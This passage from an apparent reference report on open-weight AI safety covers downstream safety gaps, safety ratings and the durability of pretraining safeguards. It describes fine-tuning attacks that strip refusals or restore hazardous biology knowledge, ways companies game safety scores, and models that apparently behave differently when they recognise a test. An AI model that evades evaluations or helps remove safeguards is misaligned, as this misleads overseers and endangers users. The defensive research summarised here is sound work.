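Missing information is the one shortage that downstream developers can't fully fix through their own effort. If Amazon doesn't publish how often Ergo refuses harmful requests, the dental software company can measure it, but it can't discover which other models' answers went into Ergo's training data. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card and a new licence to supply some of the missing information, and the burden would fall on upstream developers.

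It is harder to tell from outside whether developers lack skill or money. Closing an exposed Ollama server costs nothing, so lack of money can't explain why owners leave them open. They may not know about the risk, or may not care. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* partly blames cloud companies for advertising machines that run models from one-click templates without communicating the risks effectively. For occasional tests, lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of money, as it was in the cheap Japanese retest of GLM-5.3. Money is probably the bigger obstacle to human review, because the company has to pay for it every day.

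Hardware limits which safeguards developers can run, as well as which models. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 GB of memory at full size (two bytes per parameter) and about 7 GB when compressed to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The compressed version fits on a graphics card with 10 GB, but adding an 8-billion-parameter guard model in the same format would bring the total to about 11 GB. The owner would need better hardware or a smaller guard model. Compression also means that people often run a version of the model that nobody has tested. Of the compression formats that SentinelLABS observed, 72% were four-bit.

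Some developers are able to do safety work but have little reason to. Workshop attendees said that customers may not pay for monitoring, that companies have few incentives to report incidents, and that competition rewards speed. For example, a dental practice choosing between two booking assistants can compare prices and features, but it can't see whether either supplier reads flagged conversations. The House chairs found that American businesses often choose Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. Safety documentation is harder to compare than price or performance.

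These five shortages don't explain every gap. Attendees repeatedly asked for standards that don't exist and for independently checked tools. Even a company with good staff, a generous budget and strong reasons to be careful would still have to set its own rules for how often to retest its assistant and how far performance can drop before it switches the assistant off.

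## Ways to measure the safety capability gap

No accepted measure of downstream safety capability exists, so a company that sets its own rules for retesting has nothing to compare them with. Several organisations publish ratings that a buyer could mistake for such a measure. These ratings cover the model, the company that trained it, or how much that company discloses. They can help the dental software company choose a model, but a dental practice can't use them to find out whether anyone at the software company would notice if the assistant gave bad advice.

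### Ratings of models

Concordia AI, which wrote the release framework with Z.ai, also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It tracks models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Some of its benchmarks measure what a model can do, and others measure refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or honesty. Concordia AI gives models a capability score, a safety score and a risk index for each area.

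It also identifies a "risk Pareto frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, model B scores 70 and 40, and model C scores 60 and 50. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is more capable and less safe than C. In the results for the third quarter of 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

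Open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety scores overall in that quarter. However, most of the strongest models were closed, and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. The risk indices for hacking, biology and chemistry had risen early and then fallen in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families. Across all developers, the highest index had risen over the year by 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods.

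These results are older than every leading open-weight model of late 2026, and they describe models as their developers released them. A downstream developer that picks a model for its high safety score may lose much of that safety in fine-tuning, and the score doesn't predict how much. Similar scores for an open and a closed model also don't mean similar protection in use, because the closed model's provider adds its own safeguards.

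### Grades for upstream companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects the evidence and sends it to seven outside experts. Each expert gives letter grades for the domains in their field and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

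Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, a C+. The five graded companies best known for open-weight models did much worse.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D- | D |
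| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D- |

All five also got an F in the sixth domain, existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable AI.

The overall grade is a poor guide for someone choosing a model to build on. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall but below both on current harms, the domain that includes tests of how models behave. Even that domain's grade reflects the company as well as the model, because it covers privacy, military work and the company's record of incidents alongside benchmark results. One reviewer, for example, marked Meta down over children's safety on its services.

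The indicator closest to the concerns of downstream developers is whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the evidence for this indicator, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick with no tamper-resistant safeguards. A downstream developer can learn from this that the model's refusals may not last, but not how many would be lost by training on its own support conversations. The indicator is one of nine in its domain, so it would account for less than 2% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted everything equally.

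The Future of Life Institute's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the nine companies it graded don't include Moonshot, Thinking Machines or Amazon. Z.ai and Meta answered its survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. An F in risk assessment may mean that a company did no serious testing, or that it did some and published nothing.

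SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks in more detail. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains 780 scores. But the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework to rate. Neither organization's project would cover a downstream developer that wrote one.

### Points for disclosure

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is narrower, covering only what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton give each developer one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from a year earlier, partly because the researchers had made some points harder to earn. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta's score had fallen by 29 points since 2024, and Mistral's by 37.

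The five open-weight developers nevertheless had a higher average score than the eight closed ones in every domain. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, the highest score in any year. IBM's score alone contributes 19 points to the five-company average, so the average reveals little about DeepSeek or Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* warns that publishing weights doesn't guarantee transparency about risk assessment or downstream use, the two subjects the dental software company most needs information about.

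The researchers scored Amazon on Nova Premier, a closed model, and gave the company no points for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. Anyone who downloads Ergo's open weights can work out that model's size and architecture from the files, but not how Amazon tested it.

The index measures disclosure, so a developer can in principle earn a point by clearly describing a weak practice. Its results also age quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its scores on models including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Llama 4. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to compile the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

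### Evaluations designed for open weights

Upstream developers could make their tests more useful to the companies that build on their models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, May 2026) argues that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and ignore risks specific to open weights. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches to address those risks. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

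One argument for separate standards is that a closed provider can test a model together with the filters customers will encounter, while an open-weight developer can test only a version that other people will alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

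Tse and colleagues, who cite the same work by Paskov and colleagues, add that prompting a model and reading its answers gives only a lower limit on its worst behaviour. Testers can get closer to the upper limit by altering the weights, so auditors need the weights and access to the model's internal activity. Tse and colleagues want audits to cover fine-tuning as well as compressing models, merging them, editing individual weights and training smaller models on their answers.

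The low count of one family in 37 doesn't show that the other 36 developers were negligent. Some may have run tests they didn't publish, and some of the models may be so far behind the frontier that Tse and colleagues would accept a simplified evaluation. The review ended before Thinking Machines reported its worst-case tests of Inkling, so practice may have improved since April.

Worst-case tests need skilled staff and computing power, so requiring them for every release would favour the richest developers. Regulators could partly address this objection by requiring the hardest tests only where open release could add the most risk.

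Worst-case tests would mainly help decide whether to release a model. The dental software company also needs an ordinary-case test that shows how many refusals typically remain after training on harmless data. Amazon could fine-tune Ergo on two or three common datasets and publish the refusal rates before and after. The dental company would then know how large a drop in refusals to expect, but its customers still wouldn't know whether it had checked for one.

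### An illustrative gap score

The following measure is this reference's own illustration, not an established instrument. It compares what a deployment needs with what its operator can demonstrate, one safety job at a time. For each job k,

gap_k = max(0, required level_k − demonstrated level_k)

Both levels run from 0 to 3. For retesting after fine-tuning, they could mean:

- 0: Nobody retests the model.
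- 1: Someone tries a few prompts when there is time.
- 2: The company runs the same written test after every change and compares the results with the original model's.
- 3: The company also tests for harms specific to its product, and a failed test stops the launch.

Suppose the dental software company's assistant can read patient records and change appointments. The company needs level 3 for evaluation and retesting, because patients may act on the assistant's advice, and level 2 for the other jobs.

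| Safety job | Required | Demonstrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before launch | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Retesting after fine-tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Incident response | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Filtering | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The dental software company's gaps add up to 8, so the mean is 1.6, and the largest gap is 3. Another company with gaps of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 would have the same mean but do at least some of every job that needs level 3. The mean alone doesn't show that the dental software company never retests its model.

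The mean gap can also shrink while the most serious weakness remains. If the company raised monitoring to level 2 and incident response to level 1, its mean gap would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. This would be real progress, but the next fine-tune could still remove most of the model's refusals without anyone noticing until a patient complained.

The formula has a floor of zero so that strength in one job can't cancel out weakness in another. Without the floor, raising filtering to level 3 would add a gap of −1 and reduce the mean to 1.4, even though the company still wouldn't retest. Averages also treat every step on the scale as equal, although starting to test at all may reduce risk far more than moving from level 2 to level 3. Assessors should therefore publish all five gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, similarly recommends reporting access, robustness, documentation,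 transparency and auditability separately for open-weight models.

The result depends on the deployment as much as on the company. If the assistant only gave opening hours and needed level 1 for every job, the same company would have gaps of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.4. A hosting provider can also change the requirements. If the host filters requests under a contract, the company no longer needs to build a filter, but it needs to check that the host's filter works on the company's product.

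### Measures of results

Levels describe what an organisation does, but it can follow a good procedure badly, so assessors should also measure what happens to the model and its users.

Safeguard retention is the share of a model's original refusals that survive adaptation:

retention = refusal rate after adaptation ÷ refusal rate before

If a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards, it retained about 74% of its refusals (70/95). Its harmful answers rose from 5 to 30, a sixfold increase. Both figures are correct, and a company could choose whichever made it look better, so it should publish the original counts. Retention can also look excellent when a model was poor to begin with. For example, a model that refused 20 of the 100 requests before fine-tuning and 19 afterwards retained 95% of its refusals.

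These results come from only 100 requests, so the true retention could plausibly be from about 64% to 84%. A test of 1,000 requests with the same refusal rates would narrow that range to about 71% to 77%. The company also has to send harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would appear to have kept all its safeguards.

The choice of test requests matters more than their number. Seth and colleagues trained a lending assistant that retained 96% of its refusals of general harmful requests, but none of its few refusals of prompts intended to break fair-lending rules. Retention also differs from the safeguard-removal gap, which concerns deliberate removal.

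Assessors can also track the share of derivatives that someone retests before use. They should report it both as a share of models and as a share of traffic, because the two can differ widely. For example, if a company retests nine of its ten derivatives but the tenth handles 80% of all conversations, it has retested 90% of its models but only those behind 20% of its traffic.

Counting derivatives also misses changes that don't alter the weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after a material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. By that standard, the dental software company should retest when it first lets the assistant cancel appointments, even if it hasn't fine-tuned anything. The share of material changes followed by a retest would be a better measure, although the company would have to record its changes.

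The time to adopt a fix runs from the day an upstream developer publishes corrected weights to the day a deployment uses them. Assessors have to include operators that never update. Suppose six of ten operators install a fix after 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days, and the other four still haven't installed it after 90 days. The median is 12 days for the first six and 25 days for all ten.

This delay can give attackers an opening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before Mozilla had shipped the fixes to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Those fixes were to ordinary software, which the dental software company's servers also run. The company would probably take longer to adopt a fix to the model, because it would have to repeat its fine-tuning first.

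### Who sets the required level

The gap score depends heavily on the requirements. Lowering each of the dental software company's five requirements by one level would cut its mean gap from 1.6 to 0.8 without changing what the company does. An operator that sets its own requirements therefore has a reason to keep them low.

Nobody else has all the necessary knowledge. Amazon knows Ergo but not the dental product, and a dentist knows which mistakes could injure a patient but may not know that fine-tuning weakens refusals. Regulators could set minimum levels by type of use, but they have little existing work to draw on. Tse and colleagues note that no one has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, even for upstream developers. They also argue that adapters, hosts and deployers each need internal processes suited to their role, but leave it to others to specify how good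 these must be.

A standards body could set the levels from a few facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the system can read health records, act without approval or talk to the public. Dentists could then help write the test questions. The operator could argue for a lower level but would have to publish its reasons. Customers and insurers might demand more, since they have a direct interest in accurate levels.

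Fixed levels would sometimes be wrong. One assistant may serve ten patients and another with the same access to records may serve a million, and a standards body would be slow to notice a new kind of product. Judging every deployment separately instead would need more qualified assessors than are likely to be available.

### Questionnaires and practical drills

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to find a company's demonstrated level, and it can reach hundreds of firms. It works fairly well for facts such as which model a company uses, but badly for skill. Someone who has never seen fine-tuning weaken a model may sincerely believe that the company tests enough. Casper and colleagues write that upstream developers currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage risk, and small companies that need to reassure customers have a similar problem. An injured patient's lawyer could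 also use an honest low score against the company.

Drills provide better evidence. An assessor could give the company a version of its model with weakened refusals and see whether staff approve it for launch. To test monitoring, the assessor could plant 20 bad answers in a week's conversations and count how many the staff find. To test incident response, the assessor could ask whoever is on duty on a Saturday to restore last month's version of the model and time how long it takes.

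Another exercise could be modelled on the failed first run of GLM-5.3 at Japan's AI Safety Institute. The assessor could supply a company with testing software in which a faulty setting produces an implausibly low score for dangerous capability. If the company reads the logs and finds the fault, it has shown a skill that a questionnaire would not reveal.

A drill with 20 planted answers gives only a rough estimate of how often staff detect them. If staff find 12, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A firm that knows the date of a drill can also put its best engineer on duty. A surprise drill avoids this but may disrupt a live service, so assessors would have to run it on a copy and keep patients' data out of it. Drills also cost far more than questionnaires, so assessors could send a questionnaire to every firm and run drills at a random sample of them. This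 would show how much firms overstate their abilities in the questionnaire.

### Finding a fair sample

Assessors can't draw a random sample of downstream developers because no list of them exists. Hugging Face can count only public derivatives, and internet scans miss servers behind a firewall. Stanford University (2025) describes the industry as opaque about how people use its models. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as misuse of similar closed models and embedded marks that reveal which model a derivative came from. These signals can show what some users are doing, but they don't provide a list of companies to assess.

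Within a single industry, assessors could find suppliers through their customers. For example, they could choose dental practices at random from a professional register, ask which AI products each practice uses and trace those products to their suppliers. This would find the dental software company even though it has never published its model. Large suppliers would turn up more often than small ones, so the assessors would have to correct for the number of practices each supplier serves.

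Two incomplete lists of firms can also be used to estimate the total number of firms. Suppose hosting providers identify 200 healthcare software firms that use open-weight models, a survey of clinics finds 150, and 30 firms appear on both lists. The survey found 30 of the hosts' 200 firms, or 15%. If it found 15% of all such firms, there are 150/0.15, or 1,000. The estimate will be too low if well-known firms are more likely to appear on both lists, which they probably are.

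Companies may not cooperate even when researchers can find them. Suppose 30 of 100 firms answer a survey, the same proportion that agreed to report to Stanford CRFM, and 24 of those 30, or 80%, retest their models. The real share among all 100 firms could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 70 retest, to 94%, if all of them do. Careful firms are more likely to answer, so the real share is probably below 80%, but researchers can't tell how far below from the survey alone.

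### Gaming and validity

Once a score affects sales or insurance, companies will try to raise it in the easiest way they can. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large AI companies try to avoid very low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent. Downstream developers would probably also aim for a score that is just good enough.

A company can improve its score on each outcome measure without making its product safer. It can improve safeguard retention by training its model to refuse the exact requests in a public test. Assessors can counter this by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly. A company can also raise the share of derivatives retested by making many trivial variants and testing all of them. Finally, it can shorten its time to adopt a fix by skipping the tests that should follow, which would make its product less safe.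 Assessors can counter this by counting a fix as adopted only after a retest.

The model may also behave differently under test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models and found that their internal ability to distinguish tests from real use grows predictably with size. A downstream developer could therefore get a good result without trying to cheat. Test requests would be harder for a model to recognise if they were written in the style of the company's real conversations and mixed with ordinary requests.

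Assessors would also have to agree with one another. If one assessor gives a company level 1 for monitoring and another gives it level 3, their two-level difference is at least as large as four of the five gaps in the example. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which may protect the reviewers' independence but prevents readers from seeing how much the grades differed. A new measure could start by having two assessors rate the same companies separately and publishing how often their ratings matched.

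The hardest test of a measure's validity is whether companies it scores as having smaller gaps cause less harm. Researchers could score a group of firms and count their incidents over the following year, but they would need to count problems found by people outside the company, such as complaints from patients or errors that testers discover by using each product as a customer would. Companies' own incident counts would be misleading because a company with good monitoring finds and records more of its mistakes. It could report ten incidents while a company that doesn't monitor its product reports none.

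## Safeguards built into a model before release

Upstream developers can do some of the safety work before release by building models that stay safer when others fine-tune them. If Ergo kept its refusals through fine-tuning, the dental software company would do less harm by forgetting to retest it. Some methods try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and others try to make safe behaviour harder to lose. The evidence is better for keeping knowledge out, though a small company mostly needs safe behaviour that survives fine-tuning.

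### Filtering the training data

If a developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining (the initial training on general text), later fine-tuning has little to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They screened the text in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents had too few of these words to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise sensitive biology. They used its score to decide whether to drop each document. Because the classifier read so little of the text, it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the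 main model.

The strictest version of the filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. For the last part of training, adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, so nearly half of the flagged documents were probably harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed the questions that models could guess and added a version that hides the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on general tests outside biology.

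The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Filtering therefore helps prevent a model from regaining that knowledge, whether by accident or through deliberate fine-tuning.

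The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is cheap, but expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering would probably stop casual users but not a well-funded group with its own biologists.

The main limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A web search could supply the same information. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, made the abstracts much less useful to the models. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

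Someone who can search for the papers can also read them, so the model may add little in such cases. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models also search a field better when they have been trained on it. If they do, filtering would still offer some protection when a model has web access.

### More precise filters and active suppression

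Filtering whole documents out of the training data also removes useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Both methods worked better in larger models.

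Developers can also train a model to be worse at an unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. However, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 15 to 20 books of text. The model's general performance hardly changed, but it got somewhat worse at biology.

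None of these models is close to the frontier. The closest evidence available is discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

Filtering is more established in specialised biological models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, nobody knows how much the filter had limited the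 model's dual-use abilities.

### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Removing knowledge of weapons doesn't teach a model to refuse a request for a fraudulent invoice. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness, then used a language model to add context and warnings to much of the unsafe text and to turn the worst material into short moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages.

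All versions of the model refused nearly every harmful request after ordinary safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, as a well-meaning downstream developer might, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
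| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | About 8% |

Removing unsafe text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen the kind of request it was supposed to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. A developer that filters out weapons research could therefore still need examples of refusals. Filtering and refusal training are compatible. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did.

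Of all these methods, Safety Pretraining comes closest to what the dental software company needs. It reduces the accidental loss of refusals, and the company wouldn't have to do anything. But when O'Brien and colleagues deliberately attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models through fine-tuning, the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones. An upstream developer would also have to produce a lot of synthetic text, about 100 billion tokens in this case, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

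A related method could be easier to adopt because it needs no new algorithms or special filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text intended to encourage good behaviour to an existing training mix, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering deprives everyone of the dangerous knowledge, including vaccine researchers and network defenders. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but at the frontier this would be extremely expensive. It could instead keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of one model and publish the weights without that part. This would suit staged release, because vetted users could have the complete model first.

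In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They let text labelled as biology change only a reserved set of weights, which they set to zero after training. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

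Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run supported five versions of the model, the basic one and four with a single module each. Their results were close to those of five separately filtered models, which would have taken five times as much computation to train.

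The modules work better than filtering when some labels are missing, as some always will be in a collection of trillions of tokens. In one test, the researchers labelled only half of the data. With the modules removed, the model did about as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

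Roland and colleagues tested resistance to only about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, to represent an attacker with few resources. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also doubt that any method can cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

These methods require training a new model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead modified three existing open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. In such models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers proceeded as follows:

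1. They copied the experts that hazardous text used more than general text did, to make eight new experts per layer.
2. They continued training so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text trained the original ones to manage without them.
3. They removed the new experts and used a light form of unlearning on what remained.

Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. Its general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. The paper's abstract reports the general knowledge drop as less than 3 points because it compares the final model with the expanded one rather than the original.

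Jin and colleagues report that the WMDP-Bio score rises only to 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, this result is for a developer that fine-tunes the complete model and then removes the experts, which a downstream developer never has. When the researchers fine-tuned the stripped model directly, its score rose to 63.0%, even though they had removed life-science material from the training data. That is lower than the 78.3% that the same model reached after standard unlearning, but most of the lost knowledge had returned. Someone could train on biology papers to recover the rest.

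The removal of hacking knowledge lasted longer. The model scored 57.6% on the matching hacking test before removal, 28.2% after removal, and 35.9% after subsequent fine-tuning.

The method also removes some useful knowledge. A second model, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on ordinary biology and health subjects after its biology experts were removed, compared with 85.8% for a version that received only the unlearning. A dental company might reasonably prefer a model that knows more about health, even if it also knows more about pathogens.

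### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One common method pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other text the same. This takes much less compute than a new pretraining run. Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. It is meant to stop both careless and malicious fine-tuning from either restoring missing knowledge or removing refusals.

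Later evaluations found many tamper-resistant safeguards much less durable than their developers had first claimed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to hold up in the paper's own rigorous tests. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by outsiders at around several hundred training steps. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put it at a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

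Casper, the best-known critic of these methods, also helped develop the main alternative as co-lead of *Deep Ignorance*. But Jin and colleagues, who promote a different method, also found that standard unlearning fails after ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training makes it accessible again.

### Why durability is hard to evaluate

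Claims about durability are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and criteria for success. Results for data filtering alone vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted attack after 305 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues undid their filters with 85 to 92 million, and Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.1 million.

The models differ in size and subject, and the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model might reach that point partly by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. They also chose the learning rate that made each attack succeed fastest. A developer can't tell from these figures how long a filter would protect a particular model.

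An attacker can vary the training data, learning rate, number of steps and training method, and a defence that survives one combination may fail against the next. Attackers can also merge, prune or compress a model, and researchers have seldom tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes. A failed attack therefore shows only that the defence withstood that particular attack. Researchers who test their own defence also have little reason to search for the settings that break it.

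Few developers run such tests on their own releases. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running fine-tuning attacks before release. Thinking Machines later reported some for Inkling. A useful standard would require outsiders to choose the attacks and report the full cost, including data, of the cheapest one that worked.

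### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems. Of those that concern filtering, hacking may be the most urgent, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A filter on the pretraining text also would not have covered post-training, which is where GLM-5.3's hacking gains came from.

Nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will develop from which texts. A model might learn something dangerous by combining many harmless documents, or a filter for one subject might weaken another. Larger models also learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model they tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Filters also have to work in many languages and on images.

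Protecting a model that can search the web is another open problem. Circuit breaking helped in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but fine-tuning the model undid the protection, and no known defence withstands both web search and fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should combine filtering with other protections.

Developers could also keep a few of a model's layers on their own servers and publish the rest. They could then watch how people use the model before releasing it in full. But generating each token would require waiting for a reply from the server, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The dental software company could also no longer run the model entirely on machines it controls, which was one of its reasons for choosing open weights.

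### What the dental software company would gain

| Method | Accidental loss | Deliberate removal | Largest model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Protects against regaining knowledge, not against losing refusals | Slows it | 6.9 billion parameters; one version reportedly failed on gpt-oss | New pretraining run, some useful text lost |
| Suppression during pretraining | Not shown | Slows it more than filtering | 1 billion | About 2% more training steps, some loss in nearby subjects |
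| Safety Pretraining | Preserves more refusals | No consistent benefit | 1.7 billion | Large amounts of synthetic text |
| Modules added in pretraining | Not shown | Similar to filtering in a small attack | 5 billion | New pretraining run, complex engineering |
| Experts removed from a finished model | Partial protection | Not shown for training on hazardous text | 35 billion | Extra training, some health knowledge lost |
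| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Often fails | Usually fails within several hundred steps | 35 billion, for unlearning | Cheap, but can harm general ability |

Nobody has shown that any of these methods works reliably at the scale of GLM-5.3. If Amazon filtered weapons research out of the training data for the next Ergo, and the method worked at that size, the dental software company could worry less about one rare and very serious kind of misuse. Its assistant could provide little information about pathogens even if the company's fine-tuning destroyed the model's refusals.

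Pretraining on refusals would help prevent harmful answers to more common requests, such as for help with fraud. If it worked as well in Ergo as in Maini and colleagues' small model, harmful answers after fine-tuning might fall from about four in ten to one in twelve. The company would still have to test for the remaining harmful answers, though a missed test would matter less.

The company's most likely failures would stay the same. Wrong advice about sedation comes from gaps or errors in ordinary medical knowledge, which no filter for dangerous text would correct. A leaked appointment comes from how the company connects the assistant to its records. A safer base model would therefore not reduce the retesting the company needs.

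## Tools and support for downstream developers

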